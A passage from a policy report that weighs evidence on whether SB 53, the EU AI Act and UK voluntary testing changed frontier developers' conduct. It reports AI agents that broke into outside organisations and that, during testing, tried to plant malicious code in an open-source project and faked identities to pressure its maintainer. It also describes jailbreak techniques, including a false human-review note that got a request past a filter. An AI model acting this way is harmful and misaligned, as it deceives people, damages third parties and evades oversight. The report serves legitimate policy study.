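OpenAI may always have meant the narrower reading, or it may have adopted it when the broader one would have delayed a release. The timing of the clarification is consistent with both. Internal drafts from before the release could settle the matter, but they aren't public. The Midas Project can't take the question to court either, because SB 53 lets private parties sue only over retaliation against whistleblowers, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

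The dispute is about compliance and provides little evidence that SB 53 changed what OpenAI did. The framework dates from April 2025, before SB 53 became law, so OpenAI had reason to take its cyber precautions either way. The clarification is weak evidence that the law had an effect. A company might put a narrow reading of its framework on record because it risks a fine for breaking it, or only because it wants to answer its critics.

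The case also shows how much discretion a developer can give itself. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could do so and still comply with this part of SB 53, which requires only that a developer follow its own framework.

The training pauses of August 2026 are better evidence of a change in conduct, but their cause is harder to identify. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the internal model appeared to have reached the framework's "Critical" level. He said the framework requires OpenAI to have specific safeguards in place before continuing development at that level, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The next month, OpenAI announced that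 it had paused some training.

The company may have stopped because the breach itself alarmed it, because the framework, backed by SB 53's penalties, obliged it to, or because it was reacting to the EU's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August.

If the framework had caused the pause OpenAI announced in August, a Critical rating would probably have come first, but OpenAI didn't give GPT-6 Astra that rating until September. This makes the framework a less likely cause, though OpenAI could have paused in anticipation of the rating. Anthropic's pause, also announced in August, doesn't help much in identifying the cause, because Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations and the company was subject to the same laws as OpenAI.

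The breach is the simplest explanation for the pauses, and SB 53 might have had no part in them. The pauses could easily have reduced risk if the companies used the time to fix what had gone wrong.

### Meta

Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025. The second version of its safety framework, dated 7 April 2026, has a new title and 57 new commitments. Companies that signed the code also revised their frameworks in 2026. A researcher who looked only at those companies might credit the code for the revisions, but Meta's revision shows that a company can make a large expansion without signing.

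It doesn't show that European rules were irrelevant, because the AI Act still binds Meta. The best clue would be the gap analysis that the Commission expects from developers that haven't signed the code. If Meta wrote one in early 2026 and then added commitments to fill the gaps it had found, that would be nearly conclusive evidence that the rules influenced its framework. But Meta would send the analysis to the AI Office, not publish it. Meta could also have expanded its framework for commercial reasons, for example because it was preparing more capable models.

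Meta also became more open about its revisions, at least in form. In March 2025 it replaced the file of its first version without changing the version number. Zhu found that the new text no longer covered models that only match the frontier, just those that exceed it. The 2026 version has a new number and a changelog. The EU code requires changelogs only from signatories, and Meta had rejected the code, so it either copied the requirement anyway or added a changelog for its own reasons.

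The most important change was to how Meta treats models that reach its "high" risk level, which its changelog describes as a move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta can now release such a model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. None of the frontier rules required this, so a wish to release more models is a likelier cause than regulation. Whether the change raises risk depends on how strong the evidence has to be in practice. The expanded framework therefore shows that Meta changed its written policy, and at least one of the changes could make its conduct less cautious.

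### xAI

xAI has never published an account of its revisions that Zhu could find, so a researcher has to work from the versions themselves. They still contain clues. Until December 2025 xAI called the document a "Risk Management Framework". On 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, it published a version whose title begins "Frontier Artificial Intelligence". The document that SB 53 requires is a "frontier AI framework". The name and the date together make it very likely that the law prompted at least the new title.

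The next revision, in June 2026, removed the numerical threshold for MASK, a test of whether models lie. Under the December version, a model was acceptable for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. The June version instead has "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security.

The EU's rules are a more likely reason than SB 53 for xAI's removal of the number. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, "systemic risk" is the EU's term, and the EU's enforcement powers began about five weeks after the removal. SB 53 does impose fines for broken promises, and a numerical promise is easy to break, but if that were the reason, xAI would probably have removed the number in December, just before the fines became possible.

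Dropping the threshold may not have made much difference to safety. A model could lie 49% of the time and still pass, and xAI may have kept the test for internal use.

The lack of an explanation from xAI is more informative about SB 53. One hypothesis is that the law led xAI to explain its revisions. If that were true, there might be a 10% chance that Zhu, who was still checking documents in September, would have missed the explanation. If it were false, the chance of finding nothing would be about 95%, since xAI hadn't explained its earlier revisions either. The likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 1 to 10, so a prior probability of 50% falls to roughly 10%.

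SB 53 seems to have influenced what xAI called its framework, but not whether xAI explained why it changed the framework. METR lists xAI among the companies subject to the law, so xAI may have breached it by not justifying the change.

### Evidence that companies choose to release

One objection to such case histories is that developers decide what outsiders see. Fairfield and Charman address this by treating the evidence as "the company said X" instead of X itself, and asking how likely the company would be to say X under each explanation.

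Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise existing practices, but it was campaigning for the bill and had a reason to present it as easy to comply with. If the probability that Anthropic would make this statement is 0.9 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5. OpenAI's admission that its framework was ambiguous deserves more weight because it helped the company's critics.

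No developer has published a memo saying that it changed its testing because of SB 53, but this is weak evidence that the law had no effect, because companies rarely publish such memos. If 2% of developers with such a memo would release it, the likelihood ratio for its absence is 0.98, meaning that the absence is nearly as likely if the law worked as if it didn't. Better evidence would have to come from whistleblowers or from people who can get documents without the company's consent, such as the attorney general.

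### Stories fitted afterwards

So much happened in 2025 and 2026 that a researcher can find a law or an incident shortly before almost any revision. Writing down the rival explanations, and what each predicts, before opening the documents makes it harder to pick one of these events afterwards as the cause. If a new explanation comes up later, Fairfield and Charman say the researcher should add it to the list, assign new starting odds and redo the whole analysis.

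Some predictions are still possible for New York's RAISE Act, which requires more detail than SB 53 on a list of topics. If the act affects what companies write, large developers should add detail on exactly those topics around the end of 2026, just before it takes effect. If they add as much detail on topics that neither law mentions, something other than the act is probably causing the additions.

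Putting numbers on such judgements doesn't make them objective. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, quotes Humphreys's view that Bayesian analysis makes "the judgments we had to be making anyway" more transparent and reliable. A reader who disagrees with one of the probabilities above can change it and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### From one developer to the rest

A finding about one developer may not apply to another. Anthropic campaigned for SB 53, while OpenAI resisted the bill's approach. A study of Anthropic's compliance framework would not justify concluding that the law had the same influence on xAI.

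A case history covers only one case, which is a serious weakness in most fields because there are too many cases to study individually. Nobody could write one for each of several thousand hospitals, for example. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, probably four of them under the state laws, so researchers could study them all. Suppose case histories of the four put the probability that SB 53 changed each company's conduct at 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The expected number of companies whose conduct the law changed is the sum, 1.9. This estimate covers all four companies without assuming that any of them resembles another.

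Evaluators who study every company still have to generalise over time. A developer that resisted a law in the law's first year may adapt by the third, especially after a rival pays a fine. Case histories from 2026 would also be a poor guide to a company that trains its first frontier model in 2028.

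## UK voluntary testing and the binding EU rules

Britain relies on frontier developers to cooperate with testing, while the European Union can compel them to follow its rules. Both arrangements cover largely the same companies at the same time, so comparing them can't show what either one caused or which works better. The record is more useful for narrower questions, such as whether officials were able to test a model before its release and whether the developer fixed the faults they found.

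### How the UK institute gets access

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body, in November 2023. AISI tests how much models could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, how well they act on their own, and whether people can get round their safeguards. According to AISI, the companies that have taken part include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

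Developers give AISI early access under voluntary agreements. A developer breaks no law if it refuses access or hands over a model too late for thorough testing, and AISI may have to wait for the public version. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the government could delay or prohibit the release of a model that AISI thought might help people build weapons of mass destruction. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named no such power in his answer (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He pointed instead to laws on how people use AI, such as the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts.

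Some developers have given AISI much more than a preview of the finished product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the internal models that watch for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts so AISI's testers could keep attacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave testers the live scores its filters assign to each request.

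The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes only part of what it finds. Its blog lists joint reports with its American counterpart on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026. Its report on GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. The government also uses the results. After AISI tested Mythos, ministers warned business leaders about the model's hacking ability in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*.

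AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Outsiders can't work out what share it tested before release. When a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all provided their latest models before release, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on access (Parallel Parliament). Even Parliament has had trouble getting answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), the committee's chair complains that AISI left a request to meet unconfirmed for almost two months.

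### What the AI Office has done so far

The EU's AI Office works mainly from the frameworks, model reports and incident reports that signatories of the EU code send it. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to enforce the AI Act. It can demand more information, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. A developer that ignores a request or refuses access for an evaluation can be fined, whereas Britain has no legal penalty for refusing.

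The Commission started by requesting information from more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said it had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. They replied, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

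On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the year's incidents. It asked how many there were, where they happened, which models were involved, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

As of 24 November 2026, there is no public sign of a fine or an order against a frontier developer. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* has "investigation" in its headline but describes information requests. Virkkunen told ECO that requests always come first and that investigations may follow. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to go further, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

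How far the Act applies before a model's release is also unsettled. A Commission official told the press that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. On that reading, the AI Office may have powers over an unreleased model only after such an incident.

### Why the comparison fails as an experiment

Let a be some measure of a developer's safety with neither arrangement in place. Let u be the effect of UK testing alone, v the effect of the EU rules alone, and w any extra effect that appears only when the two operate together. A developer subject to both has:

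safety = a + u + v + w

Suppose we measure how many hours expert testers need to defeat a model's safeguards, and today they need ten. If a is two hours and w is zero, u could be seven hours and v one, or u could be one and v seven, because the total is ten either way.

Earlier periods help only a little. Developers had neither arrangement before November 2023, and until August 2025 they had UK testing without the EU's frontier duties. Even if nothing else had changed over those years, comparing the periods would show the results of neither arrangement, of UK testing alone, and of both together. It would not show the result of binding rules without UK testing, which anyone who wants to replace the testing with the rules needs to know.

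The closest example of a model without UK testing is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026 without giving it to AISI. In Anthropic's simulations, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, which AISI had tested, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic far more likely improved the newer model, perhaps partly by learning from failures that AISI and others had found in the older one, than UK testing made the older model more dangerous. Mythos 5.1 isn't a clean example of a model under EU rules either, because no organisation outside the United States had access to it at its release.

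The two arrangements also differ in aim, since AISI looks for faults in particular models while the EU regulates how developers manage risk. Counting repaired faults would therefore favour Britain, and counting risk assessments would favour the EU. The aims overlap somewhat, because AISI has also started to attack the monitoring systems that developers use internally.

AISI differs from the AI Office in more than its lack of legal powers. A Bloomberg article published by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and developers may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, describes a partnership that covers research with AISI and AI tools for public services.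 AISI would still have staff and security links that the AI Office lacks even if Parliament gave it a legal right to test models or the EU made its rules voluntary.

Each side may also owe some of its results to the other. The EU code expects signatories to use outside evaluators, so a developer might give AISI access partly to meet that expectation. (The AI Act's text does not mandate outside testing, as CSIS points out, although Virkkunen described it as an obligation under the Act.) AISI also coordinates an international network on evaluation methods that includes the EU, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). If the AI Office uses tests that AISI helped to develop, Britain will deserve some of the credit for the Office's enforcement.

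### Access before release

AISI has often had access to important models before their public release. It tested o1, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra before release, and a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that it had also had early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

By May, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, while AISI had already tested the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI did offer the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but voluntarily.

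The UK case is the best evidence that a government can get a model early without a law, but it doesn't show that a law would have failed. The UK had an established testing programme, while the Commission could not yet enforce the Act in May. The Commission's spokesperson would not say whether it had asked for Mythos.

### Repairs after a finding

The strongest evidence that voluntary testing had an effect comes from AISI's work with OpenAI, because OpenAI made fixes in response to specific findings. Between May and August 2025, AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities in its protections against biological misuse. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or correcting how it enforced its policies. AISI then attacked the new version, and they repeated the process.

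British and American government testers found that a false note claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get the request past an early Anthropic filter. They also built a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many harmful requests. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards in response instead of just blocking that technique. It doesn't say which government's testers found what, so the British testers' contribution is unclear.

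In a similar case, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a way to take over computer sessions run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day. A repair that fast was very likely a response to CAISI's finding, but it is unclear how long the faults would have stayed open otherwise. If OpenAI's staff would have found them a month later, CAISI's test removed about a month of exposure.

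The published accounts come from the companies and government bodies involved, all of which benefit if the collaboration looks successful. In remarks recorded by Parallel Parliament, Narayan says AISI has found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers fixed before release. He doesn't say how many they left unfixed, though that would be better evidence of the limits of a voluntary arrangement.

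AISI's measurements suggest that safeguards have improved. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Plausible causes of the improvement include AISI's work with developers, the companies' own research and their fear of a scandal. The time needed also depends on the attackers' tools, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

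There is no public record yet of a company making a comparable fix in response to the AI Office. The companies' replies to the Office's November questions could describe some, because it asked what they had changed.

### Access when it became costly

Cooperation is easy when it helps the developer and imposes little burden. In the summer and autumn of 2026, cooperation became riskier and politically awkward, and access was less reliable.

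The testing itself created some of the risk. In an evaluation that began on 25 July, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond their task. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. OpenAI says AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, and the incident was public within days. Anthropic, which was also dealing with break-ins during other tests, paused some outside cyber evaluations.

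On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 22 September, the companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that AISI would not get to test them.

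Access had returned by 12 October, when Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not give a full list. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

It isn't clear how much of this was the developers' choice. An American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been US policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only weeks earlier. It had also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had likewise restricted to selected American organisations. Either the US government applied its policy unevenly or Anthropic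 had its own reasons.

The episode shows that voluntary access can disappear for weeks, just when several new models are coming out. It is weaker evidence that a British law would have prevented this, because an American company with a British legal duty and a contrary request from the White House might well have followed the White House. The AI Office had its enforcement powers by then, and it didn't have access to Mythos 5.1 at release either. Whether it asked for access is not public.

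### What legal duties have revealed

A good test of a legal duty would be a case where a developer declined to answer a question before August 2026 and answered it afterwards. No such case is public. Mythos could become one, but there is no public evidence that the Commission has used its new powers to get access to it.

Incident reports are harder to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the summer's break-ins before making them public, according to officials in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The duty to report serious incidents already applied, but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for ignoring it. The companies may have reported the break-ins because they felt bound by the law or the code, or because they wanted officials to hear the news from them first.

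Virkkunen said in November that despite these reports the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. One reason she gave was that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, which is presumably why the Commission also asked about monitoring. A stricter law would not fix this problem by itself.

The law's clearest advantage so far is its reach. AISI depends on developers that are willing to work with it, while the Commission could question more than 30 companies at once, including any that would not have volunteered. The public does not yet know whether their answers contained anything new.

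### What would change each side's mind

The best argument for voluntary testing is that willing developers give more help than a law could easily specify. During the 2025 work on biological misuse, OpenAI's engineers met AISI about once a week and built special versions of their systems for it to attack. A company that provides access only because the law requires it could send lawyers instead of engineers and provide the minimum.

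The case for voluntary testing would weaken if developers again withheld their most capable models, or if they released models with serious faults that AISI had already reported to them. Outsiders would know about such releases only if AISI published how many of these faults remained at release. The case would also weaken if the AI Office used its powers to get equally deep access and found faults that were then fixed.

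The best argument for binding duties is that they still apply when a developer would rather not cooperate, for example because testing would delay a release while a competitor catches up. Under the UK arrangement, a developer can release a model however alarming AISI's findings are, whereas the EU could order that model off the European market. So far this argument rests only on the EU's formal powers. The open letter concedes that the most demanding EU duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and its signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

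The lack of fines after less than four months of enforcement proves little, since developers might be complying or the Commission might still be reading their answers. A supporter of binding rules should worry more if the AI Office still had only documents after two or three years, if it found a serious breach and did nothing, or if developers began telling the Commission less than they tell AISI.

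If the US government again asked a developer to withhold a model, and AISI and the AI Office both requested it, the outcome would be unusually informative. If only the AI Office got the model, the legal duty probably mattered. If only AISI got it, its relationships and security links would be the likelier explanation. If neither did, the US request would seem to outweigh both the legal duty and those ties.

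## California, New York and Illinois

The British and European arrangements differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one feature. The three American state laws seem to avoid this problem because they use the same thresholds and the same definition of a critical safety incident. Their clearest differences are the reporting deadline, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and the yearly independent audit that only Illinois requires, from 2028. They look like a good natural experiment, in which events outside a researcher's control determine which units a rule applies to, much as a lottery would.

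### Three laws for the same companies

Comparing states usually works because each state's law applies to different people. California's tobacco programme, for example, covered smokers in California but not in Utah. The frontier AI laws cover nearly the same developers in all three states, so from January 2027 probably no large developer will be subject to California's law but not New York's. Researchers can compare only 2026, when California's law applies alone, with later years.

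California, New York and Illinois did not make their decisions independently. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call the amendment that aligned New York's act with California's a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". In a commentary for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, Dunne (2026) says the three laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

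Even the differences between the states' laws were deliberate. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, but dropped it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

Companies are also preparing for all three laws at once. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a developer's voluntary governance framework that expressly aligns with all three. Any improvement the framework brought about in 2026 would fall in the "before" period of a study of the New York and Illinois laws.

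### What a second law adds

Suppose a developer would report an incident after 30 days if no law applied, after 15 days under California's law, and after three days under New York's. Comparing 2027 with 2026 would show a reduction of 12 days:

added effect of New York's law = 15 − 3 = 12 days

If New York had acted first, its law would have cut the delay by 27 days and California's would have cut it no further. The 12-day figure is therefore weak evidence of the effect of a 72-hour deadline in a state with no earlier law.

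The overlap with Illinois complicates this further because both 72-hour deadlines start on 1 January 2027, and either alone would produce the whole 12-day reduction. Repealing one would therefore not change the delay while the other remained.

The effect of the Illinois audit requirement is easier to isolate because no other state has one and it starts a year after the other new duties. But it will apply to every large developer at once, so none can serve as a control. Companies may also correct their records in 2027 to prepare for the 2028 audit, so comparing those two years could miss much of the effect.

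### SB 53's first year

The public knows very little about what developers have filed under SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for incident reports and for summaries of risk from internal use, but has published no count of either. Four large developers filing every three months would send 16 summaries a year. However, the law lets a developer choose "another reasonable schedule", according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, so the real number could be lower.

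There may have been few or no incident reports under SB 53. Mission Local reports that Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan called it "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. A Cal OES spokesperson told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

There is no public record of a penalty under SB 53, but the state has acted against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. His office is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

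On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. California could have brought such claims without SB 53, so winning on them would not be evidence that SB 53 works.

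The most detailed guidance on how to implement SB 53 is *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026. In it, Singer and colleagues present the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, with developers designing and disclosing their own precautions and government bodies checking their claims. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had proposed this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), before the law passed. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to settle basic questions such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to triage incident information.

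The report calls the law "California's experiment", but SB 53 mainly generates evidence about models rather than about the law's effects. An incident report might show that models can deceive their developers, but not whether SB 53 made the developer more careful. Some of the report's contributors also have ties to the institutions involved. Since working on it, one writer has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

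In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, October 2026), John Bailey compares the three laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That could be a good reason to prefer transparency laws over prescriptive ones even if nobody ever measured the laws' effects.

### A study of reporting delays

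Researchers could study whether developers start reporting incidents to California faster after 1 January 2027, even though California's own deadline will remain 15 days. If reports begin arriving within three days, the most likely reason is that companies have to write them for New York and Illinois in that time and send California the same text.

The outcome is the time between a developer discovering an incident and Cal OES receiving the report. The study should leave out incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because California already requires developers to report those within 24 hours (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

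#### Who holds the data

Cal OES knows when each report arrived, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to state when they discovered the incident. According to the text of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal-research site, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March, and the developer discovers it on 11 March and reports it on 14 March. The developer took three days to report it after discovery, but someone using the state's records would count from the date of the incident and get 13 days.

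The discovery times are in the developers' alerts and investigation records. An outside researcher can't request the incident reports, and the planned annual totals won't include delays. Cal OES would therefore have to carry out the study, or the legislature would have to commission it, and the developers would have to supply the discovery times.

#### How many reports to expect

None of the well-known incidents of 2026 led to a mandatory report in California, so the year's total could be zero. If it is, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about three reports a year for the whole industry, and the same bound applies to 2027 if the rate stays the same.

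If there were no reports in 2026, more reports in 2027 would not make the study workable, because there would be no earlier delays for comparison. Extending SB 53 to more kinds of incident would help only if the state also collected dates for similar incidents from 2026.

#### The smallest change it could detect

Suppose delays in 2026 are spread evenly between zero and 15 days, so they average 7.5 days and have a standard deviation of 15/√12, or 4.3 days. Let n₁ be the number of reports before the change and n₂ the number after it. For an 80% chance of detecting a change at the 5% level, the change has to be at least:

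2.8 × 4.3 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

| Reports in 2026 | Smallest detectable change with as many reports afterwards | With an unlimited number afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1 days | 12.1 days |
| 2 | 12.1 days | 8.6 days |
| 5 | 7.7 days | 5.4 days |
| 10 | 5.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 20 | 3.8 days | 2.7 days |

The average can't fall by more than 7.5 days, so with one or two reports in 2026 the study could not reliably detect even the largest possible improvement. If every developer reported within three days, and those delays were also spread evenly, the average would fall by six days. Detecting this would take about ten reports in each period, or five in 2026 and 23 later. The formula is rough for such small numbers. It also assumes that delays vary as much after the change as before, so somewhat fewer reports would be enough if delays became more uniform.

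Even if reporting delays clearly fell, the new deadlines might not be the cause. Bonta sued OpenAI six weeks before those deadlines, which gave the company another reason to report promptly. A developer could also shorten the recorded delay by taking longer to classify an event as an incident, so researchers should also measure the time from the first internal alert.

### Writing a law so that its effects can be measured

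Lawmakers could make such studies much easier with a few small changes. The simplest would be to add the discovery time to the reporting form. A common reference number for each incident would let officials match reports to different states. If California widens its definition of an incident, it could keep publishing a count under the old one so that the two series remain comparable.

Governments can also record a baseline before a duty starts. Illinois enacted its audit requirement almost 18 months before it begins. Independent reviewers could check how well each developer follows its framework in 2027, then repeat the checks in 2028. This would provide a baseline for the first audits, although other events could still influence any change between the two years.

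In the 2011 article "Randomizing Law", the legal scholars Michael Abramowicz, Ian Ayres and Yair Listokin argue that governments should test laws the way researchers test medicines, by randomly assigning people or companies to different rules. Lobbying and how careful a company already is would then have no effect on which rules it comes under.

A lottery could set the order in which developers come under a new duty. If two of the four large developers started first, there would be only six possible pairs, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/6, or 17%. If the four started one at a time, three months apart, there would be 24 possible orders, and the lowest possible p-value would be 1/24, or 4.2%. All four would be covered nine months after the first started. This staggered design would work only if the outcome responded within three months and the developers still waiting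 did not change their conduct.

### What an experiment with auditors found in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to organise audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report a two-year experiment that put 233 of 473 plants under a new audit system.

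The experiment's new system assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams rechecked some of their readings, and in the second year auditors could earn more for accuracy. The control plants kept the old system, in which auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% actually did.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so it can't fully separate their effects.

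Under the Illinois rules on auditors' independence, an auditor paid by the developer may still want next year's contract. The Gujarat reform removed this kind of pressure. A state could choose auditors by lottery and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, even if there are too few developers to measure the benefit.

### From hundreds of plants to a dozen developers

An experiment on twelve developers, six of them under a new audit system, would have to find an effect of at least:

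2.8 × √(1/6 + 1/6) = 1.6 standard deviations

That is nearly eight times the fall in pollution in Gujarat. Randomising would still remove the selection bias on average, but a useful improvement in safety would probably go undetected.

Filings offer more observations. If four developers each send a summary of internal risk every quarter, there will be 48 in three years. Suppose a lottery selects 24 for a full audit, and the developer learns of each selection before writing the summary. Reviewers later check all 48 for serious misstatements without knowing which were selected. If half of the unaudited summaries contained one, but only a tenth of the audited ones did, the study would probably detect the difference. Detection would be less likely if a company's errors tended to recur from one quarter to the next.

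The audits could also improve the unselected summaries, because the same staff write both, and this spillover would make the measured effect too small. Random selection would still be useful, because officials could use the errors in a random sample to estimate how common errors are overall. They would learn little about the other filings if they audited only those that look suspicious.

### The objection to experimenting with catastrophic risk

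Randomly withholding a protection against catastrophe seems unacceptable to many people, and for some protections they are right. If an audit halved a developer's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, leaving two developers unaudited for a year would add about one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. The people at risk would include many who had never agreed to take part. The experiment would also be too small to measure the effect on catastrophes, so it would expose the public to this risk while measuring only a proxy.

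The objection is much weaker when the lottery takes no protection away. Illinois will leave every developer unaudited until 2028, so a lottery that brought some audits forward to 2027 would protect the public more than the current law. If a state has enough staff to check only half of the filings, the other half will go unchecked however it chooses which to check. Officials could examine the most worrying filings first and choose at random only among the rest.

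Randomisation is therefore easiest to justify for the choice of auditor, the order of start dates and checks beyond a common minimum, but would be hard to justify for basic safeguards such as protecting model weights from theft. Developers could still object that an early audit disadvantages them against rivals, but with start dates three months apart, the disadvantage would last nine months at most.

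## Nuclear power and aviation

Severe accidents are rare in nuclear power and aviation, yet both industries have found many weaknesses in their safety measures, largely by studying events that stopped short of disaster. They had far more material to study than frontier AI has.

### How much there is to observe

| Industry | Exposure in a year | Recorded events |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | About 95 reactor-years | 165 event reports in 2024 |
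| Airlines worldwide | 40.6 million flights in 2024 | 7 fatal accidents in 2024 |
| Frontier AI | At most about 12 developer-years | No official count |

A reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors in the American fleet, including one that had not yet restarted. The airline figures come from the International Air Transport Association's safety report for 2024.

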